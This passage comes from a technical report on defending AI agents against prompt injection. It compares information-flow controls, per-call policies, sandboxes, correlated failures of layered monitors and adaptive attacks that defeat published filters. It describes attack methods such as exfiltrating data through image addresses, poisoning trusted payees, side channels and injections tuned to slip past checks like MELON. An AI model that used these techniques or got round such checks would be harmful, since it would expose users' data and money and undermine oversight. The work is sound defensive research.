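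The planning model can also ask an isolated model about hidden content and restrict the answer to yes or no. The attacker may control that answer, but a single bit can't carry an account number or an instruction, so a policy can allow the answer to influence the next step.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The completion rates in this table are for runs without attacks, and the overall figure is the simple average of the four settings.

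| System | Successful injections | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Basic agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

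The paper reports that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent. Its table shows that the gap is 8 percentage points, with the basic agent under the same policy checks. FIDES's completion rate is 34 points lower than an unprotected agent's. A stronger model reduces this loss. With OpenAI's o1, the gain over the basic agent rose to 16 points, and completion in the travel setting rose from 41% to 68%.

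The table also shows that hiding untrusted content isn't enough to stop injections. Without policy checks, the planning model could inspect a variable's contents and then continue, and 21 injections succeeded. Adding the checks reduced that number to zero.

That zero comes with two qualifications. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so their labels reflected knowledge of the attacks that a real deployment wouldn't have. They also reviewed AgentDojo's automatic scores by hand and reclassified the three attacks it had counted as successful against FIDES with policy checks. Across all the systems they tested, some of the reclassified cases were attempts that the software had blocked, but others were actions that the policy permitted or attacks that changed only the text of an answer. The guarantee covers only violations of the policy, so attacks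 of these last two kinds may still succeed.

### Per-call rules in Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler system that sits between an agent and its tools and checks each call against rules about the tool's name and arguments, without tracking where values came from. For example, a rule might allow payments only to one account. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows. Developers can add it to an existing agent without rebuilding the agent.

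Rules this specific have to change with the task, so a language model writes them. It drafts the initial policy from the user's request, which Shi and colleagues assume is trustworthy, and may propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, then compares the old policy P with the proposed policy P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, Progent applies the change automatically only when:

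A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change expands the agent's permissions and needs approval. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement, because the set of permitted calls can only stay the same or shrink between approvals.

Suppose the invoice assistant starts with permission to read mail but not to pay anyone. After it reads the fake supplier email, the policy model might propose allowing payments to the new account. The solver would classify this as an expansion of permissions and hold it for the user's approval. The user might still approve it, but the attacker couldn't get the permission without the user being asked.

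The protection is weaker if the initial policy allows payments to any account. The policy model could then propose restricting payments to the attacker's account, and the solver would accept this automatically because it only removes permissions. The guarantee would still hold, but the assistant would be able to pay only the attacker.

Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on task completion. On ASB, another benchmark for attacks on agents, it reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Both tests were static and used GPT-4o. An independent test with an attack aimed at Progent's policy model also found low attack success, but the acting model was much weaker.

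Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so the 1.0% does not measure monotonic confinement. The initial policy alone reduced attack success to 2.5%. Denying every expansion gave the lowest attack success of the fully automatic settings, and human review of the initial policy and every expansion reduced it to zero. Only 6% of proposed updates were expansions, so the user would see relatively few approval requests.

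### Sandboxes and network limits

The designs above check what a tool call means for the task. A sandbox sets broader limits on the process the agent runs in, and these still hold if the agent runs code that its developers never saw. Tallam and Miller's example is gVisor, a Google tool that isolates programs from the operating system.

Network limits are particularly useful against data theft. Willison explained in a 2023 post that an agent can leak data without an email tool. An attacker can have it put private text into the address of an image, and the user's software sends that text to the attacker's server when it loads the image. Links work similarly if the user clicks on them. Willison therefore recommends restricting links, images and the agent's own web requests to approved destinations. The restriction also has to cover the software that displays the answer, because the image request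 may come from the user's browser rather than the sandbox.

If its isolation works and no other route exists, a sandbox keeps the agent within its technical limits, but it cannot prevent misuse of a connection it permits. An assistant that can use the mail server can send private mail through it. The changed payment also goes to a permitted server, because the user's own bank handles both the correct payment and the fraudulent one.

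### Harm that the rules allow

An attacker who can't break a policy may still be able to misuse the actions it permits. Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks from Progent's scope, giving the example of an attacker who persuades a shopping agent to choose one valid product over another. In the invoice case, a dishonest supplier already on the approved list could send an inflated bill, and a rule that checks only the payee would let the payment through.

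Some harmful calls are also hard to describe in advance. On ASB, most of the attacks that got past Progent's model-written rules used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues believe even a person would struggle to tell them apart without knowing which tools to trust. When they used that knowledge to write the rules by hand, attack success fell to zero.

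Policies on tool calls also don't stop attacks that make the model give the user false answers, and CaMeL's developers explicitly leave such attacks out of scope. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the isolated model return an empty summary. FIDES could block this by requiring trusted arguments for the message that contains the summary, but that would also block accurate summaries of untrusted emails.

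A false answer can lead to a harmful action later. Suppose the assistant reports that the supplier has changed banks, and the user adds the new account to the saved payees. CaMeL would then treat the attacker's account as trusted, and the next payment would pass every check.

In these cases, the remaining protection is the judgement of a model or a person. But CaMeL's planning model never receives the email, so its training to recognise injections can't help. Only the reading model could detect a problem, and if its required output is just an account number and an amount, that output has no room for a warning. Tallam and Miller propose scanning each answer for suspicious instructions and web addresses before the user sees it. They suggest using language models for part of this scan, but an attacker could fool those models too.

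### Tasks that depend on untrusted content

A fixed plan works only if the task's steps don't depend on what the agent finds. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if at least one sequence of tool calls and final response would complete it whatever the data contained. The sequence may pass data along in variables. "Send my manager a summary of the latest three emails" is data-independent because the steps are always the same. "Do whatever the latest email asks" isn't, because the steps depend on what the email says.

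About 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks depend on data in this way, compared with 5% of its workspace tasks and 10% of its travel tasks. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES marks the conversation as untrusted once the agent reads the file, so the policy blocks the payment. Costa and colleagues count most of these failures as intended behaviour.

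A designer can let such tasks continue by asking the user for approval or by accepting a restricted answer from an isolated model. The outcome then depends on the user or on a model that has read the attacker's text. For example, an attacker could make the isolated model answer "yes" when asked whether a bill is due. The attacker couldn't choose a new tool, but could still trigger the payment step. Narisetty and colleagues consider the deepest open problem in this area to be the lack of a general account of which such tasks can be made secure.

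*AgentSys* (Wen et al., February 2026) is designed to preserve more flexibility. Its main agent gives each tool call to a separate worker, which reads the result in its own context and can create further workers for subtasks. Only values that fit a predefined format return to the main agent, so a long injected instruction doesn't stay in its memory. On AgentDojo, this isolation alone reduced attack success to 2.19%, and the full system, which adds a validator and a sanitiser, reduced it to 0.78%. When there were no attacks, the full system completed 64.36% of tasks, compared with 63.54% for the undefended agent.

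These results suggest that isolation doesn't have to make an agent much less useful, but it only partly prevents an attacker from changing the payee. An attacker's account number would pass a format check because it has the same format as a genuine one. Stopping the payment would take either a rule about where the number came from or a correct judgement by a model.

### Wrong labels and model-written policies

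Systems that track sources depend on the first label being right. CaMeL and FIDES treat the user's request as trusted, so if the user pastes in a supplier's email containing an attacker's text, that text is trusted too. The planning model may then write the attacker's account directly into the program, and the interpreter will record it as coming from the user. The main remaining defence is behavioural refusal, since the planning model reads the pasted text and may recognise the injection.

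Tallam and Miller suggest giving uploaded files their own label, so that a policy can prevent their contents from triggering irreversible actions. This works for an attachment, but the software often can't tell whether the user typed a paragraph or pasted it. Developers can also forget to label data, and Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES then treats it as trusted. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer but would block more legitimate work.

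A policy can be wrong in similar ways. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results could cause Progent to loosen its own restrictions during an update. Progent's solver addresses this by identifying every expansion, but the approver must decide whether each one is appropriate. The solver also doesn't check whether the initial policy was too broad. A vague request such as "deal with my bills" could easily lead the policy model to allow more than the user intended.

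### Side channels

The pattern of an agent's actions can leak information even when the policy is correct. Suppose an assistant contacts an outside website only when the user's bank balance is high enough to pay a bill. The request contains no private data, but when it arrives, the website's owner learns something about the balance.

FIDES does not prevent this. It enforces a property called explicit secrecy, which requires the agent's publicly visible effects to be the same in any two situations that differ only in their private data, provided the agent takes the same path in both. But the private data may determine which path the agent takes, and explicit secrecy does not limit what an observer learns from that. A stronger property, non-interference, would also limit what the choice of path reveals. Costa and colleagues rejected it as too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid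 any publicly visible action after the agent had read something private.

CaMeL has similar weaknesses, and its developers demonstrated two side channels in it. Tallam and Miller describe a program that repeats a web request as many times as a secret number, so the server's log reveals the number. A program that fails only when private data meets a certain condition can reveal one bit each time it runs. They recommend limiting such loops, handling errors uniformly and making sensitive operations take constant time.

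Behavioural refusal is little help here, because the leak may come from a legitimate plan of ordinary-looking calls. The planning model would have to recognise that the pattern of calls could reveal private data, which is a different skill from refusing a planted instruction.

### Checking CaMeL plans before they run

CaMeL normally detects a policy violation only when it reaches the relevant tool call. By then it may have made several model calls and taken actions that are hard to undo. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT to find some violations earlier. It converts the planning model's program into a map of possible execution paths, marks values from untrusted sources as tainted, and uses a standard verification tool to check every path against a set of rules.

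One of its rules covers payments:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "in every state on every path", so the rule forbids the agent from ever sending money if the recipient or the amount is tainted. The first invoice plan above breaks this rule, and CaMeLoT could reject it before the assistant opened any email. The verification tool also produces an example of the violation, which CaMeLoT turns into feedback for the planning model. The model could then use the saved payee and ask the user for the amount.

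CaMeLoT fully covered 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo. The other six depend at least partly on facts known only during execution, such as who can currently read a shared file, so CaMeL still checks them at runtime. CaMeLoT also treats uncertain sources as tainted and accounts for loop paths that may never occur, so it can reject safe plans.

CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about the order of actions, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for a simulated security team. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers deliberately chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the comparison shows that CaMeLoT can enforce a wider range of rules, not how often real plans would break them.

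An optional feature derives rules from the user's request, such as a list of the only actions with side effects that the task should need. A language model proposes the requirements in a fixed vocabulary, and ordinary code rejects invalid ones and converts the rest into formal rules. The code can confirm that a rule refers to real tools, but not that it matches what the user meant.

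## Whether layered defences fail independently

Trained refusal fails on some attacks, and structural controls permit some harmful actions. The value of combining them depends on how often both fail on the same attack. If a model follows 5% of injected instructions and a second layer lets through 10% of harmful actions, multiplying the rates to get a 0.5% attack success rate is valid only if attacks that fool the model are no more likely than others to get past the second layer.

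### The joint miss rate

Let A be the event that the acting model follows an injected instruction, and B the event that the second layer lets the harmful action through. The chance of both is:

P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B | A)

An attack gets past both layers with probability P(A) · P(B | A), where P(A) is the probability that an attack fools the model and P(B | A) is the second layer's miss rate on those attacks. Testing the second layer alone gives P(B), its miss rate across all attacks in the test set. The formula reduces to P(A) · P(B) only when P(B | A) = P(B), which is the definition of independence.

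Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten layers fail together in one in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together in 10% of cases, so nine of the layers add no protection.

Most real stacks lie somewhere between these extremes. A common measure of the overlap is φ, the correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes. For layers with miss rates p and q:

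P(A and B) = pq + φ · √( p(1 − p) · q(1 − q) )

With miss rates of 5% and 10%, a φ of 0.3 raises the joint miss rate from 0.5% to about 2.5%. That is five times the designer's estimate, but still half the model's own miss rate of 5%. Correlation reduces the value of a second layer but doesn't necessarily eliminate it, and the joint miss rate can never exceed the lower of the two individual rates.

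The layers' failures are probably positively correlated, because the model has already stopped the easy attacks. Suppose, for example, that 90% of attacks are crude and 10% are polished, that the second layer is a classifier, and that the two layers fail independently within each kind of attack.

| Kind of attack | Share of attacks | Model misses | Classifier misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
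| Crude | 90% | 1% | 2% | 0.02% |
| Polished | 10% | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| All | 100% | 5.9% | 7.8% | 3.0% |

If the model and the classifier failed independently, the product of their overall miss rates would give the share of attacks that get past both, which is 0.46%. The actual share is 3.0%. The classifier misses 7.8% of all attacks but 51% of those that get past the model, because most of those attacks are polished.

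A better-written injection would not weaken a rule that checks where an account number came from, since the writing does not change the number's source. The rule's failures depend on which outcomes it covers.

### Outcomes that a rule blocks completely

If a rule blocks every action of a certain kind, P(B | A) is zero for those actions. Correlation is then irrelevant, and so is the model's refusal rate. Refusal still matters for attacks whose goal the rule permits:

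P(harm) = P(goal permitted) · P(model fails | goal permitted)

Suppose the invoice assistant receives 1,000 hostile emails. Its developer has removed the tool for sending email and limited payments to accounts the user saved earlier. Neither measure affects what the assistant tells its user.

| Attacker's goal | Emails | Model obeys | Harmful cases, model alone | Harmful cases, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
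| Forward private mail | 500 | 2% | 10 | 0 |
| Pay a new account | 350 | 2% | 7 | 0 |
| Give the user a false phone number | 150 | 20% | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 4.7% | 47 | 30 |

The rules permit the attacker's goal in 15% of cases, and the model's overall miss rate is 4.7%. If the two defences failed independently, multiplying these rates would give about 7 harmful cases. There are 30, because the model is weakest where the rules don't apply. Training the model to refuse every forwarding and payment request would not reduce the 30 cases, but halving its failures on false phone numbers would cut them to 15.

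These figures also depend on the mix of attacks. If every attacker learned about the rules and switched to false phone numbers, 200 of the 1,000 emails would succeed.

A rule may have gaps, but if it misses only one in 1,000 payment attacks, the rule and the model together will miss at most 0.1% of them, however strongly their failures correlate.

### Fixed rules and language-model judges

Most deployed checks have larger gaps than this, so their overlap has to be measured. Yang (October 2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured it on 1,119 proposed agent actions, such as shell commands and database queries. Each was labelled with the correct response: 560 to block, 379 to allow and 180 to allow with a warning.

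One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules, each of which searches the text of an action for a particular pattern of characters. The rules came from a program that sits between an agent and its tools, which Yang introduced in *AgentTrust* (May 2026). The other four layers were language models acting as judges: GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The judges saw each action's content and parameters but not its human-written description, which often revealed the threat.

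Every layer could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review. Yang's main scoring counts an action as missed if the layer allowed it or only warned about it, so sending it for review counts as a catch. The table shows two of the pairs.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint rate if independent | Observed joint rate | Opus's miss rate on actions the other layer missed |
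|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | 9% (7 of 75) |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 49% (29 of 59) |

The last column corresponds to P(B | A). Opus did about as well on the actions the rules had missed as on all 560, but it missed almost half of those that Haiku had missed. Adding Opus to Haiku still halved the number of misses, but it would have cut them by about 90% if the two models' errors had been independent.

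Yang converts these results into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is the number of independent layers, each with the stack's average miss rate, that would produce the observed joint miss rate:

n = ln(P_joint) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates, which for two layers is √(pq). For the two pairs above:

- Rules and Opus: g = √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.1188, so n = ln 0.0125 / ln 0.1188 = 2.06.
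- Haiku and Opus: g = 0.1054, so n = ln 0.0518 / ln 0.1054 = 1.32.

The value is 2 when the two layers' errors are independent. When their failures overlap as much as possible, it falls to a minimum of 1 if their miss rates are equal and slightly more if they differ, because the joint miss rate cannot exceed that of the more accurate layer. For the rules and Opus, the minimum is 1.06.

By Yang's measure, the rules plus a judge were equivalent to 1.80 to 2.13 independent layers, depending on the pair, and two judges to 1.21 to 1.57. All five layers together were equivalent to only 2.25. They missed two of the 560 actions, or one in 280, whereas multiplying their miss rates, as if they failed independently, would predict about one miss in 280,000.

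Using judges from different companies did not noticeably reduce the overlap in their errors. Yang tested a DeepSeek model on 431 of the actions, and its errors overlapped with the other judges' errors about as much as the Claude models' errors overlapped with one another. Yang also repeated the Claude tests with fixed model versions, because the service had switched between two versions of Opus partway through the original run. Individual miss rates changed considerably, but the difference between the two kinds of pair remained.

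A layer's accuracy by itself was a poor guide to what it added to the stack. Yang tried an extra set of rules for cloud services, which reduced the rule layer's misses by about a fifth but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

### Limits of the near-independent result

Yang detected no correlation between the rules' errors and the judges' errors but did not establish that they were independent. The odds ratio is 1 when two layers' errors are unrelated, and a planned test required it to lie between 0.5 and 2 with reasonable confidence. No pair of layers passed. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the plausible range was 0.31 to 10.02.

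The rules also had an advantage on most of the actions, because Yang's project had tuned them on 300 of the actions and added new rules after failures on another 630. In each of these two sets, the rules missed about 6% of the actions they should have blocked. On the remaining set, which covered cloud services and other areas the rules were not written for, they missed 52.9% (46 of 87). If its errors are independent of a judge's, a layer that misses half of all attacks can at best roughly halve the judge's misses.

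The overlap was larger on another research team's test set of risky command-line code, from which Yang analysed 558 cases. With review counted as a miss, the rules missed 431 cases and the three judges missed between 336 and 407 each. The rule and judge pairs were only about midway between complete overlap and independence. The result on Yang's own actions may therefore depend partly on how the project built its test sets.

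Some conclusions also depended on whether sending an action for human review counted as a catch. GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 actions for review, far more than any other layer. Its miss rate was 1.4% if review counts as a catch and 9.8% if it counts as a miss. Yang lists five conclusions that changed with the scoring, all of which favoured GPT-5.5 more when review counted as a catch. For example, the apparent benefit of pairing GPT-5.5 with a judge from another company halved when review counted as a miss. Which scoring is right depends on whether a person would stop those actions, and the study included no human reviewers.

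The main contrast holds under both scoring methods. With review counted as a miss, the rules plus a judge were equivalent to 1.86 to 2.09 layers, compared with 1.22 to 1.44 for two judges.

No attacker adapted to either kind of layer. Yang notes that someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. The rules are therefore closer to a pattern filter than to a full structural control such as CaMeL. Yang lists permission-based controls as still to be tested.

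The judges are also only a proxy for behavioural refusal. They assessed prewritten actions, while an acting model decides whether to follow an instruction after reading the attacker's text in the middle of a task. A judge can be suspicious of a payment without having read the email that made it seem reasonable. The study therefore did not measure the correlation between an acting model's own refusal and a structural control, which matters most for combining the two. Measuring it would require attacking a complete agent and then testing the control on the actions the model had agreed to take.

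### Seven safeguards against jailbreaks

Another study from 2026 includes an attacker who adapts, although it covers jailbreaks rather than injections. Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (August 2026), in *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small and dated open model:

- two filters that look for statistically unusual text
- two probes that read the model's internal activity
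- a separate guard model that classifies requests
- a prompt that encourages refusal
- a method that alters copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote over the responses

An automated search wrote jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests, adapting to each safeguard separately.

In the paper's first version, all 15 pairs of defences that the researchers could measure failed together more often than chance would predict, with φ correlations between 0.30 and 0.75. A revised version fixed a flaw in how the attack generated its random choices. All 21 pairs in that version were still positively correlated, and the correlations for the 15 pairs without the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65.

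As a control added in the revision, Alotaibi and colleagues ran the same attack three times on the model with no safeguards and compared which requests succeeded. The average correlation between two runs was 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. The overlap in the safeguards' failures could therefore come from some requests being easier to jailbreak than others. The difficulty of the requests accounted for 71% or 83% of the association among the 15 pairs, depending on the method.

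Five of the seven safeguards also left the attack's success rate essentially unchanged from 74%, the rate with no safeguard. Two safeguards that never block anything will fail on exactly the same attacks, whatever their designs. Only the guard model made a large difference, cutting attack success to 3%. But when a language model rewrote the requests instead, attacks against the guard model succeeded 19% of the time, with about a thirtieth as many attempts.

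Alotaibi and colleagues then attacked combinations of safeguards as complete systems. A combination of six safeguards, without the guard model, let through 57% of attacks. When the researchers had attacked each safeguard separately, only 47% of requests succeeded against all six. The researchers attribute the difference to interactions between the safeguards.

The attack's own randomness explains at least part of it. Two separate runs with no safeguards, each succeeding 74% of the time with a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on about 67% of requests:

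0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67

The researchers attacked four pairs as complete systems. For three of them, the separate runs both succeeded on 65% to 67% of requests, while attacks on the combined pair succeeded on 72% to 76%. A gap of about this size would appear even without safeguards, but it is still a reason to test the whole stack, because comparing separate runs makes the stack look stronger than it is.

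The results on harmless prompts are better evidence that the safeguards interact, because they involve no search for attacks. When the safeguards were tested separately, at least one led to a refusal on 60 of 100 harmless prompts. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone.

### Shared difficulty and the Knight and Leveson experiment

Layers can fail together even if their designs have nothing in common. Let a(x) and b(x) be the chances that two layers miss attack x, and suppose the layers fail independently on any one attack. Averaged over all attacks, the joint miss rate is:

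E[a(x) · b(x)] = E[a(x)] · E[b(x)] + Cov(a(x), b(x))

The covariance is positive when attacks that are hard for one layer tend to be hard for the other. In the earlier example with crude and polished attacks, it accounts for the whole difference between 0.46% and 3.0%. It can be zero or negative if the layers tend to fail on different attacks. This could explain Yang's results, because a character pattern and a model's judgement of an action's purpose may fail on different cases. Yang estimated that difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint failures, depending on the scoring and the measure of difficulty, and the rest have no settled explanation.

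Software engineers met the same problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Its reliability depends on the versions making different mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee showed in theory that designers cannot simply assume that they do, as Ron, Baudry and Monperrus recount in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026).

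In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. They were told not to discuss their work, and each version had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran every version on the same million inputs.

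Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The observed number was about 100 standard deviations higher.

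Some of the shared mistakes came from difficult parts of the problem. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer's precision is limited. Others checked only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher or classroom was not the cause. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, though they also consider that testing may remove unusual mistakes and leave common ones.

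Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to them. The original paper studied one fairly small program and concluded only that N-version systems may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that they don't work. Later work by Hatton, which Ron and colleagues cite, found that using several versions can still improve reliability when their failures are correlated.

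Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from five vendors, using the same specification. The agents wrote 69 programs in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 passed the acceptance test. According to Shape of Code, two or more programs in the same language failed together on about 425 of the million inputs. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been 6 for Pascal, 57 for Python and 6 for Rust. As with Yang's judges, using models from several companies did not make their errors independent.

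Very low joint miss rates are also hard to confirm by testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when a system must be extremely reliable, because joint failures would be too rare to measure. Agent tests run into this problem at much higher miss rates because their samples are small. In one of Yang's three sets, the rules and a judge never missed the same action in 129 cases, but that result is still compatible with a true joint miss rate of about 2% of harmful actions.

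## Tests against attackers who adapt to the defence

Yang's miss rates were measured on one fixed set of actions. An attacker who sees an attempt fail can write another, and will keep whatever gets past both layers. A defence can do far worse against such an attacker than in a static test.

### What a static test leaves out

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that static tests make defences look stronger than they are. Public collections of attacks are small, many of the attacks are old, and developers often design or train a defence on similar examples before testing it. AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence in place, so any defence added to that model could have received a perfect score. When Nasr and colleagues searched for new attacks on the same undefended model, they succeeded in 75% of cases.

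The result of an adaptive test depends on the attacker's ability and on how the researchers set up the search. They need to state what the attacker knows about the defence, what feedback each attempt returns, how many attempts are allowed and what counts as success.

A Google DeepMind experiment shows how much the result can depend on the attacking model and the number of attempts. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI agents search together for injections in 100 simulated tasks, with up to 320 attempts per task. They tested models without Google's outer protections. When the attacking agents ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 4 Argon withstood the first 150 attempts on at least 99% of tasks. When the attackers ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, it withstood the first 150 attempts on 87% of tasks and all 320 on 66%.

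Feedback also helped the attacker. With Gemini 3.8 Flash on both sides, the defending model resisted attacks on 73% of tasks when its reasoning was hidden and 61% when the attacker could read it. Memory made a larger difference. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attacks from Gemini 4 Argon on 35% of tasks when the attacker had no stored strategies, and on 5% when the attacker could reuse strategies that had worked on earlier tasks. A test in which the attacker starts afresh on each task will therefore underestimate an attacker who specialises in one target.

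In this experiment, the attacker tried to make the model issue an exact tool call unrelated to the user's task, such as recording a blood pressure reading while booking a tutor. Most of these calls were harmless, so a model that would refuse to pay a stranger might still make them. The results therefore measure obedience to planted text and may overstate the risk of theft.

When a search for successful attacks fails, the cause may be a strong defence or a weak search. *RAISED* (2026), which introduces a training method against injection, reports running a published attack tool on the trained models. For most configurations the tool's score stayed at zero throughout, so it had no partial success to build on. The developers therefore did not count the result as evidence of robustness.

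### Twelve defences, attacked one at a time

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences of four kinds:

- **Prompting:** Spotlighting, repeating the user's request after untrusted text, and RPO, an automatically optimised safety prompt.
- **Training:** StruQ, Circuit Breakers and MetaSecAlign, a model trained with a later version of SecAlign.
- **Filters:** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor, all of which use a separate model to detect attacks.
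- **Hidden tests:** Data Sentinel and MELON, which look for signs of an injection in a way the attacker supposedly cannot anticipate. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with a different task and checks whether it makes the same tool calls.

RPO and Circuit Breakers are defences against jailbreaks, and the other ten are against injection.

Each automated attack repeatedly proposed texts, scored the results and used the best candidates to propose more. One used the model's gradients to choose changes, and another trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning. A third had a language model rewrite the most promising attempts, as in an evolutionary algorithm. For each defence, the researchers picked the method that seemed most likely to work.

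Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences, and in every case tested against StruQ. Against MetaSecAlign, the success rate rose from a reported 2% with AgentDojo's static attacks to 96% with adaptive attacks. The table gives results for the defences that the researchers combined with several acting models, using 80 AgentDojo cases and up to 800 attempts per case.

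| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | Median attempts to success | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 0% | 47% |
| Repeated user request | 21% | 95% | 14 | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 0% | 49% |
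| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 0% | 71% |

The attempts column, which is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, shows that the two prompting defences barely slowed the attacker, while PIGuard more than tripled the median number of attempts. But the median leaves out every case the attacker never broke, so it doesn't measure how hard a defence is to break overall. *AttriGuard* (2026) notes the same limitation in its own tests. PIGuard also cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's benign task completion from 74% to 39%.

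With Llama 3.3 as the acting model, the search succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases without information on how the defence worked and in 95% with full details. With those details, it found injections that took effect in the real run but not in MELON's second run.

A later study, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), reports a similar pattern on a small model, Qwen3-4B. Static attacks had low success rates against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. The static attacks were tested on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a subset of 40 vulnerable cases, so part of the gap may come from the choice of cases.

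Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But this compares a crowd with a single run of a program, and the best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%, only slightly more than the search. The contest is still good evidence that a system can be unsafe even when an automated search fails to break it.

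Nasr and colleagues tested no structural control of the kind described earlier. They left out CaMeL, AgentDojo's tool filter and another system that plans before reading untrusted text because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, since an injection can't add a tool call to a fixed plan. They suggest testing such systems on tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads. They also left out AgentDojo's banking tasks, where an attacker may only need to change the payee.

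### Ten defences in AutoDojo

A later benchmark, *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), did test structural controls against an adaptive attacker. It covered two prompt-level defences, four filters and four system-level defences, which restrict the agent's actions. Two of the system-level defences, CaMeL and Progent, appear earlier in this report. Of the other two, ROPE tracks the origin of sensitive arguments and blocks a call if any of them comes from untrusted content. DRIFT uses a language model to plan the permitted actions and check later steps against the plan, so it is partly a model-based check.

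The attacker in this test was much more limited than the one in Nasr and colleagues' study. It knew the general kinds of defence in use but not which one it faced, and it saw only how many times each injection succeeded. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, used those counts to rewrite the injection over six rounds. The same text had to work on several different user requests, as it would have to for an attacker who doesn't know who will read it. The benchmark set the goals, which were either to trigger a tool call the user hadn't asked for or to insert the attacker's values into a call the user had requested.

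Ma and colleagues ran five acting models on banking, Slack and travel tasks from AgentDojo. They also ran two of the models on coding, shopping and daily-life tasks from AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, but did not test CaMeL there. The table shows the AgentDojo results for GPT-4o-mini, an old model that was easy to attack, which makes the differences between defences visible.

| Defence | Class | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Benign task completion |
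|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | Prompt | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
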